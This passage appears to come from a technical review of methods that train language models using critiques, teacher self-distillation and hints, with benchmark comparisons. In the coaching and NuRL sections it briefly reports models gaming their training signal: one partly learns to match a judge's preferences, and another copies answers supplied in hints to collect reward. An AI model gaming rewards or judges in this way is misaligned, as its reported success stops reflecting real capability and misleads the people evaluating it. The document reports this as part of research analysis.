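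The other objection is that SDPO may not correct early tokens that lead to later mistakes. Suppose the model can begin solving 3(x − 2) = 12 either by expanding the bracket or by dividing both sides by 3, and it makes mistakes only when it expands. The feedback might not change the probability of either opening. SDPO would then correct the later "2" but not the choice that led to it. In a two-step problem built to show this, Agrawal and colleagues prove that purely local correction gets stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while an update that counts later effects reaches 2/5.

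DistIL therefore gives each token a penalty based on the average cross-entropy over the rest of the attempt, which would make the model less likely to expand the bracket. But cross-entropy is also high where the teacher spreads its probability over several tokens, even if the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. The penalty may therefore discourage openings that lead to passages with several reasonable continuations.

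On the same four science subjects, after five hours of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. Olmo3-7B averaged 71.9%, 68.8% and 62.7% respectively. Scores for individual subjects are noisy. With SDPO, Qwen3-8B scored 63.6% on biology in these runs and 56.8% in the original experiments, although its four-subject average was almost identical. On the LiveCodeBench problems, the solve rate was 48.2% with DistIL, 46.7% with SDPO and 40.5% with GRPO.

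The most demanding test used 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 512 attempts. The feedback was a correct worked solution to each problem. The next table shows average accuracy over five other sets of mathematics problems. OPSD is a related self-distillation method whose loss gives the same local corrections as cross-entropy but does not account for later effects, so comparing it with DistIL roughly separates the effects of DistIL's two changes.

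| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| SFT on the solutions | 52.4 | 65.2 |
| GRPO | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| SDPO | 56.1 | 67.3 |
| OPSD | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| DistIL | 58.5 | 68.0 |

The models learned nothing from GRPO, as expected when every attempt fails, and imitating the solutions made both models worse. DistIL's gains of 1.6 to 2.7 points are modest, but on problems the model hadn't trained on. Counting later effects seems to have helped more than changing the loss. In a separate test on materials science, DistIL was less accurate and less stable without the penalty for later effects.

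### Saving feedback for complete failures

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses critiques to train on problems from which GRPO learns nothing, but it doesn't distil token by token. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, GPT-4o summarises what went wrong and how to fix it, and the model makes eight more attempts with this summary placed in its reasoning. This happens at most twice per problem. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them in the usual way. If all of them succeed, a separate loss makes them more probable relative to the earlier failures.

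Training with *MulFeRL* on 4,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three tests of science, general knowledge and the use of theorems from 44.5% to 58.0%. GRPO reached 52.0%, SDPO 52.4% and RLTF-FM 53.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, *MulFeRL* averaged 45.7% and GRPO 40.7%, while SDPO and RLTF-FM scored slightly below GRPO. *MulFeRL* took more computing time than the RL baselines because it can make 24 attempts at a hard problem.

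This success is a little surprising, because the extra updates happen while the model can still see the feedback. When Song and colleagues rewarded second attempts made with feedback visible, first attempts hardly improved. *MulFeRL* puts the feedback in a fixed slot that stays empty at test time, which may make it easier for the model to work without feedback. But replacing the slot with ordinary prompting lowered scores by only about 1 point on MATH500 and 3 on a small competition test, so the slot can't be the whole explanation.

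### Turning critiques into general advice

A critique of one attempt may be too specific to help with anything else. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, add a step in which a model called the coach turns its assessment of an answer into advice for similar tasks. In their example, a chapter for a Morocco travel guide calls the country, the food and the culture "amazing". The coach's advice is to vary the descriptions and to support general claims with details that a reader can picture. The teacher reads this advice, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities, as in SDPO. (In a sequel, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, train the coach instead and leave the model it advises unchanged.)

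Ye and colleagues trained on 7,500 real user requests and compared the method with GRPO, which used a score from 1 to 10 based on the same criteria. GPT-4o judged the results. The models in the table acted as their own coach or judge.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, coach | OLMo-3-7B, GRPO | OLMo-3-7B, coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out requests | 79.2 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 37.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
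| WildBench | 18.4 | 21.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| ArenaHard | 30.5 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 26.2 |
| Creative writing | 74.3 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

GRPO improved Qwen3-8B more than the coach did on the training requests but less on new ones, which suggests that the model had partly learned to match the judge's preferences. Coaching could have the same problem if the coach's assessments were biased, because the student would learn those biases in more detail.

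A test with Qwen3-1.7B supports the idea that the general lesson in a critique transfers best. The model scored 68.6 on held-out requests with the coach's advice and 67.9 with the full critique, barely above GRPO's 67.7. On the instruction-following test IFEval, it scored 68.8% with advice and 64.6% with full critiques, compared with 68.0% before training. Ye and colleagues think that a teacher reading a critique starts to write like a critic, and that the student copies this. However, the model still scored 68.1 on the held-out requests when the teacher got only the list of criteria, with no comment on the student's answer, so reading the answer and drawing a lesson from it added only half a point.

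Those results came from a frozen teacher. When Ye and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B's teacher with the improved student after each pass through the data, the model's score on held-out requests rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but its IFEval accuracy fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. When they also mixed in ordinary prompts and used the starting model as the teacher for those, IFEval accuracy rose to 79.9% and the score on held-out requests did not fall.

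## Whether token-level feedback training helps on unseen problems

SDPO's coding scores came from its training problems, so it was unclear whether the model would do better on new ones. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* and found that it mostly did not. They evaluated SDPO and on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a similar method whose frozen teacher reads a reference solution, on code, science questions, tool use and mathematics. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3-7B.

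### New problems instead of new tests

For code, the team split the LiveCodeBench problems in half and trained on only one half. They also held back some of the automatic tests for each training problem. SDPO's teacher received error messages and, where one existed, a successful attempt at the same problem. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after 200 training steps, averaged over four runs.

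| Model | SDPO, training problems with held-back tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO taught the models to write working programs for the training problems, not just programs that pass particular tests, but it didn't help them solve other problems. The new half contains only about 65 problems, so each is worth about 1.5 points, and the two Qwen results are better read as no gain than as a loss. Olmo's drop is too large to read that way.

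The team also reproduced SDPO's lead over GRPO on the training problems after 80 steps, roughly when Hübotter and colleagues made their comparison. GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen models after about 160 steps, but not on Olmo.

For science and tool use, Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time and tested it on all five. They gave the teacher only a correct attempt, with no written feedback. The middle columns show accuracy (%) on new questions from the training domain, and the last two show the average change in points on the other four domains.

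| Training domain | SDPO, same domain | GRPO, same domain | SDPO, other domains | GRPO, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO learned faster at first, but by the end the two methods were about equal on the training domains, averaging 66.1% and 67.0%. SDPO also hurt accuracy in other domains. After SDPO training on physics, accuracy on tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%. That figure varied widely between runs, and a drop this large may partly reflect a broken output format rather than a lost skill.

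### A gain that didn't need the solution

The mathematics experiments tested whether OPSD's teacher uses its reference solution at all. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before the answer. The original OPSD experiments turned this mode on for the teacher and off for the student, so the teacher had both thinking mode and the reference solution as advantages over the student.

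To separate them, the team gave the teacher the right solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. The next table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy (%) on three mathematics competitions with thinking off. Before training, the model scored 19.3%.

| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's thinking mode on | Teacher's thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
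| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| Solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

The gains came from the thinking mode. The student learned to write long, exploratory answers even with the mode switched off, and often added a stray end-of-thinking marker. Including the right solution had no measurable benefit, and leaving it out worked best. Across all models and settings, Olmo among them, including it gave the best result in only 3 of 18 comparisons, each time by less than a point.

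Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the directions in which the methods change a model's weights. They measured the cosine similarity between each method's update and the one GRPO would make on held-out problems, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. For Qwen3-8B on code, GRPO's update on the training problems had a similarity of +0.12, while SDPO's had −0.17. In mathematics, all 24 OPSD variants on Qwen models had negative values. In principle, a tiny step in a direction with negative similarity makes the model worse on new problems. But this is weaker evidence than the test scores, because it describes only the start of training, and some of the OPSD variants with negative values later raised accuracy by 14 to 25 points.

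### Learning to stop checking

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, propose a cause for the losses. A teacher with the solution in its prompt is unlikely to predict words such as "wait" or "maybe". The student learns to match those predictions and stops writing such words, although it doesn't have the solution and still needs to reconsider its steps.

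The team gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B different amounts of help with 100 mathematics problems and counted ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

| What the model read | Correct | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning passage | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
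| A full solution with its reasoning passage | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Training on answers it wrote without help lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers it wrote while it could read a full solution lowered accuracy to 20.2%. An earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), similarly reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model on correct answers with expressions of doubt suppressed cut its accuracy on the same competition from 80.0% to 43.3%.

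SDPO did similar harm when Kim and colleagues used it to train the 7-billion-parameter model on a broad set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning passage from the teacher's solution made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it.

In one problem from that competition, each cell of a grid with two rows and three columns must contain a digit. The rows, read as three-digit numbers, must add up to 999, and the columns, read downwards as two-digit numbers, must add up to 99. For example, 008 above 991 works. These are the solutions from two trained copies of the model, shortened and reworded.

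- *After GRPO:* The digits in each column add up to 9, so the top row determines the bottom one. The top row must also add up to 8. There are 45 ways to do that. Let me check 800 above 199: the rows give 999 and the columns give 81 + 9 + 9 = 99. Could I have missed a condition? Leading zeros are allowed, since the example has them. The answer is 45.
- *After SDPO:* The top row adds up to 8, and the digits in each column add up to 9. Each column has 10 possible pairs, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 arrangements. The example in the problem fits. The answer is 1,000.

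The second solution derives the condition that the top row adds up to 8 but doesn't apply it when counting. It checks only an arrangement already known to work. Trying 123 above 876 would have exposed the mistake, because those columns add up to 81. This is one pair of answers chosen by the researchers, so it illustrates the explanation but adds little support for it.

A weakness of the fine-tuning experiment is that the confident answers were also about a sixth as long, so they left out much more than expressions of doubt. A more direct test changed GRPO so that each of the ten words received an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in a correct attempt. The model's answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, but by less than under SDPO. Suppressing doubt therefore seems to be part of the cause. The rest may come from suppressing other phrases, or from losing the reasoning that disappears along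 with them.

Confidence does less harm when the test problems resemble the training problems. The chemistry questions in SDPO's original tests covered only six types of problem, for which a short routine may be enough. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. This fits the losses across scientific subjects, since a routine for chemistry helps little in physics. In one exception to this pattern, SDPO with thinking off raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AMC 2023, an easier competition, from 67% to 73% while halving the length of its answers.

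### What the teacher reads

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that giving the teacher less information is not a simple fix for the overconfidence that too much information may cause. They kept the teacher and student in the same thinking mode and varied only the teacher's prompt. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, for five models on four mathematics competitions. The columns show the maximum length of the training attempts.

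| Teacher's extra information | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The final answer did the most harm, although it contains the least information about how to solve the problem. But more information wasn't reliably better. Adding a long reasoning passage to the full solution lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 35.3% to 30.8% and made no real difference to Olmo-3-7B-Think's.

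Qwen3-1.7B improved even when the information given to the teacher was false. Its score rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher read correct whole-number answers, and to 40.8% or 42.2% when the teacher read wrong ones, depending on how the team had altered them. Olmo got worse with every version. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models, which may be what happened here. They add that one AIME question is worth more than three points and that two random seeds can give scores as much as 15 points apart. The small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one kind of information works better than another.

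In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave a teacher model the solutions to problems that Qwen3 models had failed in all 12 attempts. This raised the teacher's success rate from under 3% to between 41% and 64%, depending on model size. When the teacher continued from an attempt that already contained a mistake, having the solution raised its success rate by 22 to 26 points. But when asked whether partial attempts were correct so far, the teacher flagged only 13% to 26% of those with mistakes.

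A teacher can evidently use a solution to finish a problem without identifying the student's error, which is a serious limitation for a method that relies on the teacher to correct individual tokens. Qiu and Agarwal also confirmed that OPSD's largest gains came from the thinking mode. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, students whose teachers were given only the problem scored 15.2 and 8.6 points higher than students whose teachers were also given the solution.

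There is less evidence on error messages. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests on training problems, training with error messages beat GRPO only when the teacher was also given a correct solution. The re-test on new coding problems gave the teacher both error messages and correct solutions, so we can't tell from it whether the error messages helped, had no effect or caused some of the harm.

### Whether a critique is safer than a solution

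There are two reasons to expect a critique to work better than a solution. A critique such as "Your first step leaves the 2 alone" identifies the mistake, which a teacher that reads only a solution tends to miss. It also leaves most of the problem unsolved, so the teacher should have more reason to keep expressing doubt.

A short message isn't necessarily safe, as the results for final answers show. Many critiques also contain most of a solution, like GPT-4o's seven-step review of the problem about a sphere inside a cone. Ye and colleagues suspected that their teacher picked up a critic's writing style and passed it on to the student.

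The closest direct test is a small pilot by Qiu and Agarwal. GPT-5.6-Sol found a mistake in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for fixing it. The teacher, which could read the instruction and the full solution, then wrote a correction starting from the mistake. Qiu and Agarwal kept the corrections that led to the right answer and fine-tuned the student on them in place of some or all of its OPSD training.

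The student got better at predicting corrections to new attempts but no better at recovering from its own mistakes. When corrections replaced all of the OPSD training, average accuracy on five competitions fell below that of the starting model, by 7.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.4 points at 8 billion.

This result is discouraging, but it is only weak evidence about critiques on their own. The teacher could also read the solution, and the student learned by imitating whole corrections rather than by matching the teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempt. There were only 20 to 25 held-out questions, and the starting models already answered 86% to 92% of them correctly.

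In more encouraging work by Song and colleagues, training with critiques from a larger model improved unaided first attempts on mathematics problems from other collections. However, they kept the reward throughout and trained on second attempts or on predicting the critique. A critique that only locates an error is probably safer than a full solution, but the evidence is mostly indirect. A proper test would train separate models on the same problems with a critique, a full solution, a critique of a different attempt or no extra text, then compare them on new problems.

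### Which earlier results still stand

SDPO's lead on LiveCodeBench now looks like faster learning of familiar problems. Its science results still hold for new questions of the same types, but its lead over GRPO mostly disappears with longer training, and performance on other subjects declines. DistIL was compared with SDPO and GRPO on the same science subjects and coding problems, so those comparisons need similar retests. Its gains in mathematics are stronger evidence of generalization because they were measured on problems outside the training set, but showing that the content of the solutions caused them would require a control with unrelated solutions.

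The re-tests don't affect SDPO's success at finding a first solution to a hard problem, because that result never depended on transfer to unseen problems. They also provide little evidence about Critique-GRPO, the methods from Song and colleagues, or MulFeRL, which all keep a reward and don't train the student to match an informed teacher. Adhinarta and colleagues restrict their conclusions to tasks with checkable answers, so those conclusions don't challenge the coaching results on writing and general requests.

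OPSD also still has the advantage of needing less compute than GRPO, at least for small models. In a matched comparison on mathematics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to 38.0% with OPSD in 0.66 GPU-hours, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours to reach 37.1%. On models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO beat OPSD by about 2.6 points, and OPSD left both models scoring lower than before training.

### Limiting how far the student drifts

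Qiu and Agarwal tested a repair called Purified OPSD, which keeps the full solution in the teacher's prompt but discounts the teacher's preferences that come only from the solution. With thinking on for both teacher and student, ordinary OPSD left the Qwen models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting scores after 100 steps, while the purified version left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. Without extra text in the teacher's prompt, the teacher and student would have been identical in this setup and training would have changed nothing, so the gain had to come from that text. This is a modest counterexample to the claim that solutions don't help.

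*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) introduces GEOSD, which limits drift in two ways. It weakens the teacher's training signal towards words that the student gives a very low probability, and it penalises the student for moving far from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.81 and the student gives it 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the strength of the pull towards that token is proportional to the teacher's probability, 0.81. GEOSD instead uses

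pull = √(teacher's probability × student's probability)

which is √(0.81 × 0.01), or 0.09. If the student later comes to see the token as more likely, the pull grows. The penalty handles the many small changes that can still add up, and the recent copy is replaced at intervals so that the student can keep learning. GEOSD also adjusts the size of each weight update according to how much it would change the student's predictions.

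The models were trained on competition mathematics, with a correct solution in the teacher's prompt. The table shows average accuracy (%) over ten runs. The mathematics columns cover four test sets from other sources, and the last column covers three programming tests, although the training included no code.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Olmo-3-7B-Think, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, code |
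|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.2 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| GRPO | 53.6 | 47.6 | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| Self-distillation with cross-entropy | 43.8 | 42.6 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
| GEOSD | 60.5 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 48.5 |

On held-out problems from the training collection, ordinary self-distillation did slightly better than GEOSD with two of the three models and slightly worse with the third, Olmo. Those scores gave no sign that ordinary self-distillation made the models worse on the other tests.

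No single part of GEOSD explains its success. With Qwen3-8B, using only the new measure of pull gave 52.4%, and using only the other two parts gave 50.6%, below the untrained model. Revealing more of the solution to the teacher steadily improved GEOSD's results on new mathematics problems but eventually made ordinary self-distillation much worse. The amount of information may therefore matter less than how hard training pushes the student to act on it.

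Jukić and Titov acknowledge that their mathematics tests mainly change the source and difficulty of the problems. The code results are a better test of transfer to a new subject, but the gain was only 1.9 points, or 1.2 over GRPO, though it was consistent across runs. The starting scores in mathematics are also oddly low, since Li and colleagues measured 63.5% for Olmo-3-7B-Think on what should be harder tests. If a tight limit on answer length caused the difference, some of GEOSD's gain might come from finishing more answers within the limit.

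### Hiding parts of the solution

*MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) instead changes what the teacher reads. The method splits a correct solution into short passages and makes several copies, each with different passages hidden at random. The teacher scores the student's attempt once with each copy, and the student learns from the average of these scores. A continuation that looks right only when following that particular solution should score lower on average than it would if the teacher read the full text.

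The average can be unreliable at positions where the copies lead to very different predictions, so MASS gives those positions less weight. It also learns which passages influence the teacher most and varies their visibility more often.

RLSD is another fix, in which rewards set the direction of each correction and the informed teacher sets its size. After training on 30,000 mathematics problems, the models' average scores (%) across three competitions were as follows.

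| Model | Before training | OPSD | RLSD | MASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 44.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 68.1 |

MASS beat OPSD by 4 to 5 points with every model. The gain on OLMo is especially useful evidence because that model has no thinking switch that could explain it. Under MASS, expressions of doubt fell slightly early in training and then recovered, while under OPSD they kept declining, as Kim and colleagues' explanation would predict.

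The lead over RLSD is less certain, because the three competitions have only 90 questions in total and 2 points is about two questions. All three are mathematics competitions, so MASS has shown gains on new and difficult problems only in the subject it trained on.

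## Hints on problems the model cannot yet solve

In self-distillation, the teacher sees the solution but the student does not. A simpler method is to train the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, but give it a hint made from part of the solution. The reward still depends only on the final answer, and the model gets no hints at test time. Researchers mostly reserve hints for problems on which every attempt fails, because GRPO provides no training signal on those.

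### Why a hint restores the signal

GRPO needs a mixed group, meaning one with both right and wrong attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then for 8 attempts

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate on the problem | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a success rate of 1%, the model needs about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to get one group it can learn from. A hint that raises the rate to 50% makes almost every group useful, but one that raises it to 99% is no better than no hint, because nearly every attempt then succeeds.

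The right amount of help therefore depends on the model and changes as it improves (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*). The need for help varies in the same way. Over a whole GRPO run on mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B failed every attempt at 40% of the training problems, compared with 10% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1% for Qwen3-4B.

Training with a hint makes a correct attempt more probable when the prompt includes the hint, but the test has no hint. One remedy is to drop the hint from the prompt when computing the update, much as Critique-GRPO drops its critiques. Liao and colleagues tried this, and average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. They attribute the drop to less stable learning, caused by the mismatch between the prompt that produced the attempt and the prompt used to train on it. So most hint methods train on the hinted problem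 and rely on the skill carrying over to the original.

### How much to reveal

One example shows what hints of different strengths look like. The problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56. It also has to be greater than 16, and the only divisors of 56 that qualify are 28 and 56. So b is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

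| Strength | Hint, reworded |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | Write both numbers as ordinary expressions in b, then restate the condition using a simple linear expression. |
| Level 2 | If b + 7 divides 9b + 7, it also divides any combination of the two in which b cancels. |
| Level 3 | Subtract 9(b + 7) from 9b + 7. Now b + 7 has to divide a constant, so list the divisors. |

The hints above level 3 are an explanation of why the answer is 70 and, at the highest level, the answer alone. Each higher level makes the model more likely to succeed and leaves it less to work out.

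### Opening steps of a solution

Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), from Yuxiao Qu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the beginning of a known solution as the hint. The newsletter The Batch describes the method in *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*. The team picked mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They gave the model longer and longer openings of each solution, up to a quarter of it, until the model finished correctly. Then they trained the model with GRPO on an equal mix of the hinted and original problems.

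Once a model has learned to finish from a good position, it only has to reach such a position by itself, which is easier than finding the whole solution at once. The equal mix is important because the unhinted copies let the model practise reaching that position.

On AIME 2025, POPE reached 53.1% accuracy on a single try, compared with 49.6% for ordinary GRPO, a gain of about one question. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, POPE scored 37.8% and GRPO 31.0%. With 16 tries per problem, POPE's lead shrank to 1.2 points on AIME and 3.7 on HMMT.

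### The knowledge a problem needs

Hints that give the opening steps of a solution are specific to that solution. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced NuRL, a method that uses more general hints. Before training, the model reads each problem with its correct answer and explains why the answer is right. It then condenses the explanation into a short statement of the knowledge the problem requires, without the steps or the answer.

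The model first trains with plain GRPO until its scores stop rising. After that, it gets hints, but only for problems on which all 8 of its attempts fail. It then tries each of these problems 8 more times, with the hint in 7 of the prompts. The eighth prompt has no hint, to reduce the risk that all the new attempts succeed.

The team compared four kinds of hint, and accuracy fell steadily as the hints gave more away. Accuracy was highest with general statements, followed by the first quarter of a solution, the full explanation, and the answer itself. When given the answer, the model learned to copy it to collect the reward, which doesn't help on problems where no answer is provided.

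Timing turned out to matter as much as content. These are Llama-3.2-3B's scores with general hints.

| When the model got hints | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never (GRPO) | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| From the start, on every problem | 53.4 | 24.8 |
| From the start, after complete failure only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| After GRPO levelled off, on every problem | 53.1 | 26.6 |
| After GRPO levelled off, after complete failure only | 58.0 | 28.3 |

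Only the last version beat training without hints, and only slightly. The other versions hurt performance, even though the hints were the kind that works best. Hints are therefore riskier than the mixed-group calculation suggests.

Across six benchmarks, NuRL scored an average of 1.6 points higher than GRPO with Llama, 1.8 with OctoThinker-3B and 0.8 with Qwen3-4B. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hints, the gaps grew to 3.4, 3.0 and 1.4 points.

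Chen and colleagues also argue that hints raise the upper limit of what a model can do. They let Llama try each question 1,024 times and counted a question as solved if any try was right. On GPQA, Llama solved about 63% of the questions after training with GRPO, 69.7% with NuRL and 95.2% with NuRL using o4-mini's hints. But GPQA is multiple choice, and a model that guessed at random among four options would get practically every question right at least once in 1,024 tries. The 95.2% may therefore show mainly that the model's answers became more varied.

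### Hints the model writes for itself

In SAGE (Liao and colleagues), the current version of the model writes the hints during training. It first attempts each problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, it reads the reference solution, writes a level 1 hint and tries again. If it still fails, it moves to higher hint levels, up to level 3.

To compare sources of hints, the team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 4,500 very hard problems, holding the level fixed within each run. The model averaged 53.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 54.1% after training without hints. The table gives its average after training with hints.

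| Hint level | GPT-5's hints | Own hints, written before training | Own hints, written during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 57.1 |
| 2, trained twice as long | 56.5 | 55.4 | 58.3 |

Every kind of hint beat no hint. The kinds mostly differed by about one percentage point, though fresh hints led by more in the longer runs. Starting with no hint and raising the hint level only after a failure did slightly better still, at 59.2%.

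Both these results and NuRL's fit the view that a strong model writes better hints than a weak one, and that updating the hints during training can make up for the difference. In NuRL, a stronger model's hints were clearly better than the model's own, but the model wrote its own hints before training, like those in the middle column. GPT-5's hints also beat the middle column at two of the three levels.

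The two papers' results also seem to conflict on how much a hint should reveal, since level 3 hints did at least as well as level 1 hints here. But none of the three levels gives the answer, whereas NuRL's two worst kinds of hint usually do. Giving away the answer seems much more harmful than giving away the method. The final answer was also the most damaging thing to put in a self-distillation teacher's prompt.

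### Learning to need the hint

A model can improve on hinted problems without improving on the originals. Suppose it always fails to solve 3(x − 2) = 12, and the hint is "the left side expands to 3x − 6". The model can then finish with algebra it already knew, and GRPO rewards it for solving 3x − 6 = 12, which doesn't teach it to expand the bracket. The hint "try dividing both sides by 3" leaves the division to the model, so success with that hint is more likely to carry over to the original problem.

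Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a measurement. For an attempt that the model made with a hint,

hint reliance = log P(attempt | problem and hint) − log P(attempt | problem)

A value near zero means the model was about as likely to write the attempt without the hint. A large value means the attempt depended on it. Averaging over the correct attempts, they prove that

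success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with it × e^(−average reliance)

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and the average reliance is 1.6, it must already succeed at least 10% of the time without the hint. If the average reliance is 6.9, that guaranteed minimum drops to 0.05%.

The result describes the current model and doesn't predict how it will perform after training on the hinted attempts. It also implies that a hint can't both greatly raise the success rate on a very hard problem and keep reliance low, because lifting success from 1% to 50% takes an average reliance of at least log 50, or about 3.9. The guarantee is therefore strongest on problems where the model needed the hint least. It's still plausible that solutions the model could almost have written by itself make better training material, but experiments would have to show this.

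Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write the hints. This hinter reads the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The main model makes 8 attempts with each, and the hinter's reward for a hint is

hint reward = chance of a mixed group × e^(−reliance per token ÷ 0.3)

The first factor is the earlier formula applied to the success rate with that hint. Negative reliance counts as zero. A hint that gives away the answer or a key calculation gets −0.2 instead. The attempts made with the best hint then replace the failed ones in GRPO. Dividing the reliance by the number of tokens is a practical choice to keep long and short solutions comparable, and the guarantee above doesn't cover it.

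The reliance factor changed the kind of hint the hinter wrote. In one problem, a segment of length 1 slides along the x-axis, and two lines join its ends to two fixed points. The task is to find the curve that the lines' intersection traces. With the reliance factor, the hinter suggested in 18 words that the model write the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate it. Without the factor, the hinter used 108 words to assign coordinates to both ends and list the equations to write. The model succeeded 13% of the time with the short hint and 38% with the long one. If the reward counted only mixed groups, the long hint would score 0.98 and the short one 0.66, so the short one gets the higher reward only if its reliance per token is lower by at least 0.12.

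A less reassuring example is a problem about finding the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid. The paper presents the hint as conceptual, but it ends by describing the result as "just above 25", and the answer is exactly 25. A hint can evidently pass both the leak check and the reliance test and still reveal most of the answer.

Even so, the reliance factor helped. Averaged over six mathematics tests, Llama-3.2-3B trained with HiLL scored 24.6% with the factor and 23.7% without it, compared with 21.9% for GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 44.2%, 42.7% and 41.1%. The hinter was a Qwen3-4B model that is far better at mathematics than either learner, so some of the lead over GRPO may come from its knowledge. That knowledge can't explain the whole lead, because an earlier method, Scaf-GRPO, used hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2 and did no better than GRPO. Each training step takes 2.6 to 3.8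 times as long with HiLL as with GRPO.

### Fading the hints out

The clearest evidence that hints can backfire comes from *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), which compared the weight changes that would improve Qwen3-8B on hinted problems with those that would improve it on the originals. The two directions were often almost at right angles, so progress on the hinted problems did little for the original ones, and vice versa.

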